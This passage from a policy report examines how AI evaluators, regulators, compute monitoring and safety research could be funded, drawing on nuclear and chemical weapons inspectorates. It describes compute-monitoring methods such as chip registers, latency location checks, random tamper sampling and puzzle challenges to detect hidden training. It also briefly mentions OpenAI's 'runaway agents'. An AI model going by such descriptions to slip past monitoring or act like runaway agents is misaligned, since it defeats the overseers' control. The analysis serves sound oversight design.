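C and the oversight body would get the full report, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. If someone contested the findings, the administrator could pay a different IVO to re-examine them, using a reserve whose spending neither C nor the first IVO could block. The fund would also set money aside to develop shared tests and train new evaluators.

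Like the Gujarat trial, the design uses central assignment and re-checks. But Gujarat assigned auditors at random for a flat fee, whereas the fund would choose among bids. Bidding makes sense when the work varies so much, but it gives evaluators a reason to please the fund's administrator. An administrator under pressure to keep developers happy could favour bidders with a reputation for being undemanding. The committee's published rules and the oversight body's quality reviews would have to prevent this.

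There may also be too few evaluators to rotate. If only two teams can test a model for biological weapons and one of them used to work for the developer, the committee has no real choice. The money set aside for new entrants should help, but slowly. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations active in AI evaluation, so they may have an interest in creating such a fund.

No American law has created a fund through which developers pay their auditors. California's new law has the state certify independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 2028 but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028 by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. An auditor that depends on one developer's fees would struggle to meet that requirement, which is a good argument for such a fund. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would hire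 their own auditors.

### An industry-funded regulator

Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, want a single body to do the testing. In June 2026 Google proposed an organisation modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Hassabis called in a July essay for a similar body under federal supervision. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling the model in the United States.

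Developers cannot shop around if there is only one regulator. They could still influence it collectively, since they would pay for it and sit on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to credit ratings and worry that even a board with a majority of public members can drift towards the industry's priorities as its members' own interests change.

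Thomas, who would fund such a body through a charge on compute providers, relies mostly on the make-up of its board to keep it independent. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would likewise give independent governors a majority of two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together, so that no company had its own seat. The supervising agency could order the body to write a rule, and could impose its own if the body failed to respond adequately.

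Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win majorities among both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. He thinks this would select people the industry respects. It would also give the industry a veto, because on a board with five industry governors, any three could block a candidate they thought too strict.

He expects competition to encourage enforcement, because some developer will always gain when the body enforces a rule against a rival. That seems plausible when a rule hurts one company more than the others. But when a rule costs all of them money, they all have a reason to keep it weak, and a handful of members would find it easy to agree.

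Nguyen and colleagues would divide the funding by task. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested", while developers would fund shared testing equipment and software. Public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND, would do the evaluations. Each agreement would tie together a developer's multi-year funding and access to its models, so that the developer couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

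Keeping industry money out of the standards would be fairly cheap, because they are only part of the Institute for Progress's figure of $24.6 million a year for developing standards and evaluations. The FDA's experience supports funding standards separately from evaluations, since the drug industry gained influence by negotiating deadlines and spending limits rather than by paying for particular decisions.

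### Testing by the state and the White House plan

Government testers funded by taxpayers don't depend on the developer for money, but they may still need its cooperation. Tech Policy Press has criticised CAISI for depending on voluntary agreements with the companies it tests. A government can also have reasons to be lenient with a company, such as wanting the company's models for the military or hoping to beat China in AI.

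The European Union's AI Office is in a stronger position, because developers can't lawfully refuse it access. Stan also reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts to its scientific panel in June. The office's small staff is now a bigger worry than its independence.

In a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, Duflo and colleagues had government inspectors visit a random set of plants more than twice as often. The inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties, and average pollution didn't fall significantly. Independent testers likewise won't make AI models much safer if nobody acts on what they find.

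For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the White House seemed close to choosing an industry-funded regulator. Thomas describes a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for a body modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. In July the plan was with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The administration has so far relied on voluntary arrangements instead. TNW reported that a mandatory 90-day government review of new models became a voluntary 30-day one, which the White House then declined to publish. Semafor reported that officials had briefed only a few companies, and that others might not volunteer because they didn't know what the review involved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

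In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as self-regulation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the developers' September commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

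## How states have shared the cost of inspections, and what that implies for compute monitoring

International weapons inspectors have much the same problem as AI evaluators, because they inspect the governments that pay them. A government that dislikes an inspectorate can't switch to a more lenient one, but it can pay late or not at all. The inspectorates for nuclear material and chemical weapons have both come close to running out of money in 2026 for this reason.

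### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. According to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a Korea Times column by John Carlson and John Tilemann, the agency has about 800 inspectors, who make almost 3,000 checks in the field each year.

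Each IAEA member owes an assessed contribution, which is set by a fixed formula. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed collecting €439.0 million for 2026, at an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro, of which €172.4 million was for safeguards. The formula starts from the United Nations scale. It raises the American share from 22 percent to 25 percent, which costs the United States about €13 million more a year. It leaves the 21 smallest payers at 0.001 percent each and multiplies every other member's share by 0.962 so that the shares total 100 percent. China's share falls from 20.0 percent to 19.2 percent.

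The agency uses a separate scale to divide the cost of safeguards among its members. Safeguards became much more expensive in the 1970s, as countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency had more plants to inspect. Developing countries objected to paying for inspections that mostly took place in richer countries, and wanted the agency to spend more on medicine and farming. Members agreed to shield them from most of the cost, and a group of richer countries made up the difference. The richer countries later objected because some of the shielded countries had grown much wealthier, and in 2000 members agreed to phase out the relief.

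Little of this shielding remains. The agency still classes 122 of its 180 members as shielded, but only one category of shielded members pays a reduced rate, 88 percent of the normal share. A country in that category with a normal share of 0.1 percent would pay about €152,000 towards safeguards in 2026 instead of €172,000. This discount is currently due to end in 2032.

The scale is based on ability to pay. A rich country with no reactors pays on much the same basis as Japan, whose nuclear plants take up a lot of the inspectors' time. One practical advantage is that a country can't cut its bill by hiding a plant or arguing that it needs fewer visits.

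Voluntary contributions fill some of the budget gaps. Carlson and Tilemann trace the need for them to the 1980s, when a group of large Western contributors began holding UN agencies' budgets flat, first after adjusting for inflation and later in cash terms. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, from the IAEA, keeps the budget flat in cash terms and lists some activities as unfunded unless members volunteer the money. When the agency began checking Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal, it relied on voluntary contributions for part of the estimated €9.2 million annual cost. Carlson and Tilemann warn that such contributions can give donors too much say over what the agency does.

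The more urgent problem is late payment. The United States and China account for 45 percent of the budget, according to The Korea Times, and both have increasingly paid late. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million in May 2026, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. By June the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members hadn't paid for the year, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

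It's harder to show that inspections suffered. The agency spent 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025, slightly more than the year before, so late payment had not yet reduced its work much. Mainly, managers had to plan without knowing when the money would come. The only formal penalty is that a member more than two years behind loses its vote. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to prevent long defaults, but it doesn't apply to a country that pays eleven months late every year.

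### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to making those who create the risk pay. A country that possesses chemical weapons must pay to destroy them. It also pays for the inspectors who verify the destruction, unless the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decides otherwise. A country that abandoned chemical weapons in another country must also pay to destroy them, so Japan pays to destroy shells that its army left in China. All members share the cost of inspecting ordinary chemical plants, using an adjusted version of the scale that sets contributions to the UN budget.

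The countries with the weapons did not pay reliably. In 2002 the US Congress's audit office found that the OPCW had overestimated how much it would collect from them, and had cut back inspections when the budget fell short. Russia had the largest stockpile and said it couldn't afford to destroy it, so other countries helped. The United States alone spent about $1 billion on one Russian destruction plant. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it said it couldn't pay either, and other governments covered the cost with voluntary contributions. Richer countries therefore often paid costs that the responsibility principle assigned to the countries with the weapons.

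The rule also produced little income once the world's declared stockpiles were gone, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023. OPCW (2025) adopted a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, of which countries with chemical weapons or former weapons plants were expected to repay only €247,835, or 0.3 percent. Almost all the rest comes from assessed contributions, so the organisation now depends on its largest payer, the United States, which owes about 22 percent of them.

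The United States has not paid most of its share. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), published in September, includes a letter from chemical weapons experts warning that the country still owed $17 million for 2026. The OPCW's financial advisers had predicted in July that it might have to start cancelling or postponing inspections by mid-August. By mid-October the United States had paid about 20 percent of its contribution, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Washington Post story.

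*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget in late November. The shortfall was nearly €21 million, and the organisation tries to keep a reserve of €8 million to €9 million for late payments. The director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

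The work at risk includes destroying weapons. Inspectors confirmed in May that Syria had found dozens of chemical weapons left over from Bashar al-Assad's government, and by September Syria had destroyed just over half of them under the inspectors' supervision. The mission depends mainly on voluntary contributions, although members set aside €438,498 for it from earlier years' surpluses. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that the American halt in funding endangers the search for the rest of Syria's chemical weapons.

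Inspections would have been cut even if every member had paid on time. Before the American arrears became a crisis, members had approved only 210 inspections of chemical plants for 2026, 13 percent fewer than the 241 a year that were normal before the pandemic. The Indian delegation objected in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that a flat budget could still have paid for all 241. When members adopted the budget, India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) urged the organisation to return to that number in 2027.

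### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already runs more than 300 monitoring stations worldwide. They record vibrations in the ground, sounds in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. The CTBTO spends roughly $130 million a year, and the treaty's signatories pay on the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. The United States pays the largest share even though it hasn't ratified the treaty.

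This system also bases contributions on ability to pay, but a country can have its contribution reduced to reflect what it spends on setting up stations. Countries that host one type of station, which supplies extra earthquake data on request, have to pay most of its running costs. Some poorer hosts have struggled to do so, although the data help everybody.

The United States raised the main objection to the cost of verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed ratifying the treaty, decided to keep paying for the monitoring stations but not for preparations for on-site inspections. This in effect made part of an assessed contribution voluntary. The stations kept working and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

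Some countries still pay late. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists the countries that had paid in full by 23 August, including Canada, France, Germany and Japan. China wasn't among them. A payment a few months late probably does less harm here than at the chemical weapons inspectorate, because inspectors can't travel without funding, whereas seismometers keep recording for a while, though stations eventually fail if they aren't maintained.

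### Inspections between the United States and Russia

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had no common budget. In general, the inspecting country paid its own inspectors and flew them to an agreed airport, and the host country then provided their transport, housing and food. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 in total.

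The inspecting side paid for most of the information it wanted, as the benefit principle recommends. Equal quotas made the burden roughly equal, even though the American economy was many times larger than Russia's. Each government could count the other's missiles without asking anyone else for money, and neither could weaken the other's inspectors by withholding dues.

The inspections stopped for reasons other than cost. The two governments suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western visa and flight restrictions prevented its own inspectors from making visits. It suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Paying separately protects inspections from a budget dispute, but a host can still refuse to admit inspectors.

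### What compute monitoring would have to fund

Existing proposals for monitoring AI chips borrow a lot from these arrangements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording it in a register. Inspectors would follow chips from owner to owner, check some at random, and collect reports on how large data centres use them. Features built into later chips could help with these checks. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They cautioned that some of this technology had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

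The register would probably be the cheapest part. Chip makers already give their products serial numbers and know who bought them, so most of the work would be recording resales and following up with owners who don't report them.

Location checks need more equipment. A server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the location, and could show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in China. Most of the cost is in building the network of servers and getting the software right.

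Inspections of data centres would cost more, because inspectors have to travel. They would compare the chips in a building with the register and look for signs of tampering, but they needn't examine every chip. If someone has tampered with 2 percent of the chips in a hall, inspectors who check 150 at random have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one that was tampered with, whether the hall contains 10,000 chips or a million. The cost of inspections therefore depends much more on the number of sites than on the number of chips.

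Inspectors also want to know what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be running an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. That privacy matters to a company with trade secrets and even more to an army.

Tamper-resistant hardware is the hardest part to budget for because it is still a research problem. The host worries that a monitoring device will leak its secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. Arms-control researchers have a partial solution. The two sides make several identical devices, and the inspectors choose one at random to install and take others apart to check that they haven't been rigged. This means paying for more devices than are installed.

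Few estimates exist for the cost of compute monitoring, so the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections are a useful starting point. Dividing the agency's safeguards budget by its roughly 3,000 yearly checks gives about €57,000 per check, including laboratories and analysts. At that rate, visiting 100 large data centres four times a year would cost about €23 million. But a 2025 draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If there were 10,000 such clusters, visiting each one once would cost about €575 million.

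The threshold therefore matters far more than the inspectors' salaries. Belfield expects the rules to cover the five to ten biggest companies, because he assumes the most capable models will keep needing vast amounts of compute in a few places. He accepts that his proposals would be less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made concentrating compute unnecessary. The inspectors would then need either a lower threshold and a much larger budget, or another way to find dangerous models.

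Inspections can also impose costs on operators that wouldn't appear in the inspectorate's accounts. If an inspection stopped 100,000 chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each, the operator would lose $250,000 every hour, several times the cost of the average nuclear check. Under nuclear safeguards agreements, each side generally bears its own costs, but the agency reimburses extraordinary expenses that it has requested and approved in advance. Applying the same rule to data centres would give inspectors a reason to choose methods that don't interrupt the work. But if reimbursements came out of the inspection budget, high costs at a data centre could also discourage inspectors from visiting it.

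### Who would pay under each arrangement

Suppose a new monitoring agency needed $100 million a year: $10 million for the register and location checks, $50 million for inspections, and $40 million for research on tamper-resistant hardware. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 percent. Its list was far from complete, but the shares are enough to show how the cost-sharing rules differ.

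| Share of a $100 million bill, in $ million | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban model: UN scale | 22 | 20 | 58 |
| Nuclear safeguards model, without the remaining discount | 25 | 19.2 | 55.8 |
| Chemical weapons model: hosts pay for inspections, all members for the rest | 48.5 | 17.5 | 34 |
| Bilateral model: equal numbers of visits | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Under the UN scale, members with hardly any AI chips would pay more than half the bill. Poor countries would pay very little, but rich ones such as Japan, Germany and Britain would pay a much larger share of the bill than their share of the world's compute. They might accept this in return for protection from AI developed elsewhere, particularly if they also got a vote and saw the results. The test-ban rule on offsetting costs would suit the hardware budget. A government that designed a secure monitoring chip and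 gave it to everyone could deduct the cost from its dues, as long as other members could inspect the design.

Under the chemical weapons model, host countries pay for inspections, and Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could reasonably ask why they should pay to inspect an American company's data centre. The host gains rent and jobs, but the company chooses what to run there. For abandoned weapons, however, the convention charges the country that left them rather than the country where they lie. Under a similar rule for compute, the home country of the company that controls the chips would pay. This rule could be difficult to apply when a Singaporean firm rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese laboratory, and the inspectors would first need to know who the customer was.

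Unlike the income from chemical stockpiles, the income from a charge on hosts wouldn't shrink as the agreement succeeded, because data centres will remain and their number is growing. That growth would make a fixed cash budget a particularly bad idea. If the number of sites doubled every year while the budget stayed flat, the money for each site would fall by seven-eighths in three years.

The bilateral model gives both sides equal quotas, but China would have five times as much compute to inspect in America as America would have in China. Suppose instead that each country made visits in proportion to the other's compute, and the visiting side paid 80 percent of the cost of each visit. China would then make five-sixths of the visits and pay $70 million of the $100 million, while the United States would pay $30 million. The country with less compute would pay more because it would have more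 to inspect. This is almost the reverse of the responsibility principle, and it gives China a good reason to prefer an international body.

Governments could collect their shares from chip makers instead of paying them from taxes. Chip makers are an obvious source because, as Belfield points out, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list. If makers sold five million advanced chips a year at $30,000 each, a charge of $20 per chip would raise the whole $100 million and add less than 0.1 percent to the price. Buyers would probably pay most of the charge.

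However, a one-off charge at sale is a poor way to cover a cost that recurs for as long as the chip works. It would be better to include the cost of the register and the location software in the price of the chip, and charge cloud firms and other data-centre owners a yearly fee towards inspections. A single American supplier shouldn't collect the money for everyone, since China would hardly accept paying its inspection dues through Nvidia, and Chinese chip makers would then pay nothing.

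Smaller countries have a fairly strong reason to pay even if they doubt the bill is fair. Belfield proposes that only countries that follow the agreed safeguards could import advanced chips. Losing access to chips would hurt a country much sooner than losing its vote after two years of unpaid dues. The threat wouldn't work against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it becomes less effective against China as China makes more of its own.

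### When the two biggest payers distrust each other

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute and would be the largest payers under every model. In the example, they would together pay 42 percent of the monitoring bill on the UN scale, 44 percent under the nuclear agency's basic shares, 66 percent if hosts paid for inspections, and all of it under the bilateral model.

Charging hosts may therefore be fairer but leave the agency more vulnerable if a large contributor stops paying. Suppose the agency kept a reserve of $10 million, about the same proportion of its budget as the chemical weapons inspectorate aims for. If the United States stopped paying, the reserve would cover the US share for five and a half months under the UN scale, but for only two and a half months if hosts paid for inspections. If China also stopped paying, the reserve would last less than two months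 with hosts paying for inspections.

A large payer can also use its contribution to influence who runs the organisation. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the first head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its dues if he stayed. Member states voted him out. Bustani thought the United States wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which might have got in the way of the coming war. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that his dismissal was unlawful. If a compute monitoring agency got half its money from Washington, a Chinese official could cite this case as a reason not to admit its inspectors. An American official would have similar doubts about an agency that relied on Beijing for funding.

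Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1980s, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. They fund it equally, although Brazil's economy is much larger. The IAEA also makes its own checks in both countries. The example is encouraging, but it is an easier case than the United States and China because relations between Argentina and Brazil had already improved before they created the agency.

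The same approach could work for compute if other countries paid enough to sustain the agency. For example, the United States and China might each pay $30 million of a $100 million budget, and the other members $40 million. Neither rival could claim that the other owned the agency, and 70 percent of the budget would remain if one of them stopped paying. China would pay much more than its share of compute implies, but it would see far more American chips than it would have to show of its own. Other members would pay less than on the UN scale and still have a say in the agency's decisions.

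To make late payment less useful as a threat, the two countries could deposit each year's contribution before the year began. The agency could then use the money even if relations worsened during the year. The countries could also agree never to attach conditions to the money, although a legislature can always refuse the next deposit.

It would help if neither government had to take the agency's word for the results. The test-ban organisation sends its stations' data to member governments, whose own scientists can check the analysis. A compute-monitoring agency couldn't share all its data this way, because raw records from a data centre could reveal military work or a company's training methods. But both governments could examine the devices and software, and receive the same simple answer on whether the chips were where their owners said. Each would also keep paying for its own satellites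 and spies, as both sides did throughout the nuclear treaties, and could compare their findings with the agency's reports.

The $100 million is less than OpenAI's daily revenue at its third-quarter rate, so neither government could plausibly say it couldn't afford its share. If one stopped paying, the reason would almost certainly be political, and the other should treat the missed payment as an early warning that the first might soon stop letting inspectors in.

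## Whether shared safety research can rest on voluntary money

A company or government loses nothing by never paying for safety research, because it can still read the published results, whereas a country that stops paying for weapons inspections can lose its vote. Research is therefore the easiest of the three services to leave others to fund, and much of the money for it now comes from gifts.

Suppose four developers have $10 million each, and every dollar spent on shared research returns 40 cents to each of them. A developer that gives a dollar loses 60 cents, while the group as a whole gains 60 cents. If all four give everything, each ends up with $16 million. If one keeps its money while the others give, it ends up with $22 million and the others with $12 million each. If only one gives, it ends up with $4 million and the others with $14 million each. Giving everything therefore costs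 a developer $6 million whatever the others do, even though all four would be better off if everyone gave than if nobody did.

Each developer could promise to give only if the other three do. Refusing would then leave it with $10 million instead of $16 million. But the threat to cancel is not entirely credible, because three developers that went ahead without the fourth would still have $12 million each, and the fourth knows it. A government could also match the gifts, but if it added a dollar to each dollar given, the giver would get back only 80 cents. The government would have to add more than $1.50 before a purely selfish developer gave anything. People in laboratory contribution games are more generous than a purely selfish developer would be, but not reliably.

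### Why the largest member often pays most

Free-riding is less of a problem when one party has much more at stake than the rest. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used this idea to explain why large members of an alliance pay a disproportionate share of its costs. In 1964 the United States spent about 9 percent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg spent less than 2 percent. Across NATO, richer members tended to spend a larger percentage, with exceptions such as Portugal, which was fighting wars in its colonies.

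The same thing can happen with research. Suppose the first dollar of research returns $2 to a large party and 50 cents to each of three small ones, and these returns fall steadily as the budget grows. If the large party's return falls to $1 at a budget of $50 million, it will pay for that much and no more. Each small party would get only 25 cents from another dollar, so the small parties pay nothing. The large party pays the whole bill but gets 57 percent of the benefit. The budget is also too small, since the four parties together would gain from raising it to about $71 million.

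Olson and Zeckhauser found that the pattern didn't hold for NATO's shared airfields and pipelines, where members had agreed what percentage of the costs each would pay. A small member that gets 25 cents of benefit from each extra dollar spent would never pay the whole dollar itself, but if its share is 10 cents, it has a reason to want a bigger budget.

The ozone layer provides the best evidence that the kind of privileged group Blomquist and colleagues describe can exist for a global problem. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run and bring Americans more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country made cuts. When the benefits of acting alone exceed the costs by that much, a country has good reason to act even if others free-ride.

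So far AI doesn't fit the theory very well. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, yet its AI Security Institute has several times CAISI's budget. American developers' own safety research may explain some of the gap, since a government may see less need to pay for work that its companies already do. But a developer that funds research alone will probably study its own models first and can keep the results to itself.

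### What donors have given so far

The best-known joint fund set up by developers is small. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes an initiative of just over $10 million, begun in October 2023. The Forum is an industry nonprofit, and the money came from its founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in that much revenue in a little over two hours. Spread over three years, the fund would pay for about ten technical employees at CAISI.

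Demand for the AI Safety Fund's money far exceeded the supply. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, more than $5 million went to 11 of over 100 proposals in the second round. The fund's independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the Forum, the developers' own trade body, took over. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow, urgent projects.

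The fund also restricted its grants to research on model versions that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That makes sense for donors who want to protect unreleased products, but it excludes research before release, when a developer can still fix a fault cheaply.

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads, has raised more money from a wider group of backers. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gave the company's contribution as $7.5 million. Other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business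 AWS, Anthropic and several charities.

More than 800 applicants sought funding from the Alignment Project, and 60 received grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The grants went to mathematicians and economists as well as computer scientists. One team is applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI systems. Few companies would pay for such work, because it may take years to produce anything they can use.

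However, researchers can't plan around a fund that depends on what donors offer each year. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of applications in summer 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. A university that hired a researcher on a two-year grant in February has no assurance of another grant.

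Company foundations could make voluntary giving much larger. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave away only about $41 million that year, but its giving has since grown quickly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a New York Times story, reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

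Only part of this money is for safety research. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* announced more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation has also pledged a combined $25 billion to resilience and medical research. It didn't say at the time how quickly it would spend the money, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

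The foundation's wealth consists mainly of shares in OpenAI, the company whose models most need studying. The $25 billion pledge is 15 percent of its holdings, and would be 30 percent if OpenAI's value halved. Other donors' money also depends on the value of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's runaway agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. It estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year, but that money depends on two AI companies selling their shares to the public. If AI share prices collapsed, donors would have less to give just as developers were looking for costs to cut.

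The United Nations relies on existing budgets and gifts for its work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI's risks and benefits, and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support it within existing resources. The United States voted against appointing the members. The panel doesn't fund research. Guterres has separately called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, more than 80 times what the Alignment Project has raised. The fund would pay mainly for skills, data and computing in developing countries. That could help those countries test the models they import, but most of the money wouldn't go to shared safety research.

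### Dues and gifts in older institutions

Governments have funded shared research through compulsory dues for decades. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states and collects more than a billion Swiss francs a year from them. Its 1953 convention bases each member's share on its average national income over three years. Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the total. CERN publishes its results, so non-members can read them for free, but members also get votes, jobs and contracts, which give them a reason to stay.

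Joining CERN is still voluntary. Spain left in 1969, partly over the cost, and rejoined in 1983. CERN also has an advantage that an AI research fund would lack, because no European country could easily afford a giant particle accelerator alone. Physicists who wanted one had to persuade their governments to share it. But a government can fund AI safety research one small grant at a time, and can cut its spending slightly whenever it chooses.

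At the World Health Organization, relying on gifts rather than dues left some programmes short of money. By 2020–21, members' dues covered only 16 percent of its budget. Donors supplied most of the rest and usually specified how to spend it, so polio eradication was well funded while programmes on diabetes and heart disease struggled. In 2022 members agreed to raise dues in steps until they covered half the core budget by 2030–31. They approved increases of 20 percent in 2023 and again in 2025.

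The United States, which owed 22 percent of the World Health Organization's dues, left in January 2026 without paying about $260 million that the WHO believed it owed. A 20 percent increase in the other members' dues brings the total back to only about 94 percent of what it was. The United States had also been one of the largest voluntary donors. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. Dues did not stop the United States from leaving, but an organisation can still plan around the fixed sums its remaining members owe.

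The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has been more stable. Since 1991 richer countries have used it to help poorer ones replace ozone-destroying chemicals. Every three years governments negotiate the total, most recently $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and divide it among the richer countries using an adjusted UN scale. Most have paid, although Russia and some other formerly communist countries fell behind in the 1990s. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that spends the money, and its decisions need a majority of each group.

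An AI research fund could copy this arrangement fairly easily. Nobody knows the right amount to spend on safety research, so members would have to negotiate the total, but they wouldn't have to renegotiate each member's share every time. Setting the total for three years at a time would also suit research better than annual gifts. But the ozone treaty had two advantages that AI lacks. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals it phased out.

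The closest precedent for companies is the Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that has studied air pollution since 1980. The EPA and vehicle makers founded it and agreed to split its cost equally, with the makers dividing their half roughly by sales. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, a separate one reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whichever side they favour. Neither the EPA nor the makers pick the researchers. In 2000 the institute confirmed a disputed link between fine particles and early deaths, which strengthened the case for regulating the vehicle makers that had helped fund it.

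The makers had a good reason to contribute. In 1977 Congress barred them from using emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed credible evidence about what exhaust does to people. An even split with the government is the same as a one-for-one match, which returned only 80 cents on each dollar a developer contributed in the four-developer example. A legal duty can make up the difference if a developer that stayed out would have to spend more than 20 cents on its own research for every dollar it saved. A law that required developers to show that a new model posed no unreasonable risk would give them a similar reason to share the cost of working out how to show it.

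The record so far suggests that gifts work well for starting research programmes and paying for unusual ideas, but poorly for keeping a programme going. To sustain a programme, a fund needs its members to agree in advance on the share each will pay, and there should preferably be some disadvantage to staying out.

### Paying in compute

Developers often find it easier to give compute than cash, and safety researchers at universities badly need compute. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that AWS and Anthropic were providing dedicated compute to the Alignment Project. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together offered up to £200 million "in resources" for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The full amount would be more than seven times everything the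 Alignment Project has raised, but "up to" and "resources" make it hard to know what the gift is worth.

Suppose a company gives researchers a million hours on chips that rent for $2.50 an hour, and announces a gift of $2.5 million. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle and cost 25 cents an hour to run, the gift cost the company only $250,000. If customers were waiting to rent them, it cost the full $2.5 million. The value to the researchers may be different from either figure, since compute can't pay salaries. Credits for one company's models are useless for studying another's, and the company may be able to see what the researchers are doing.

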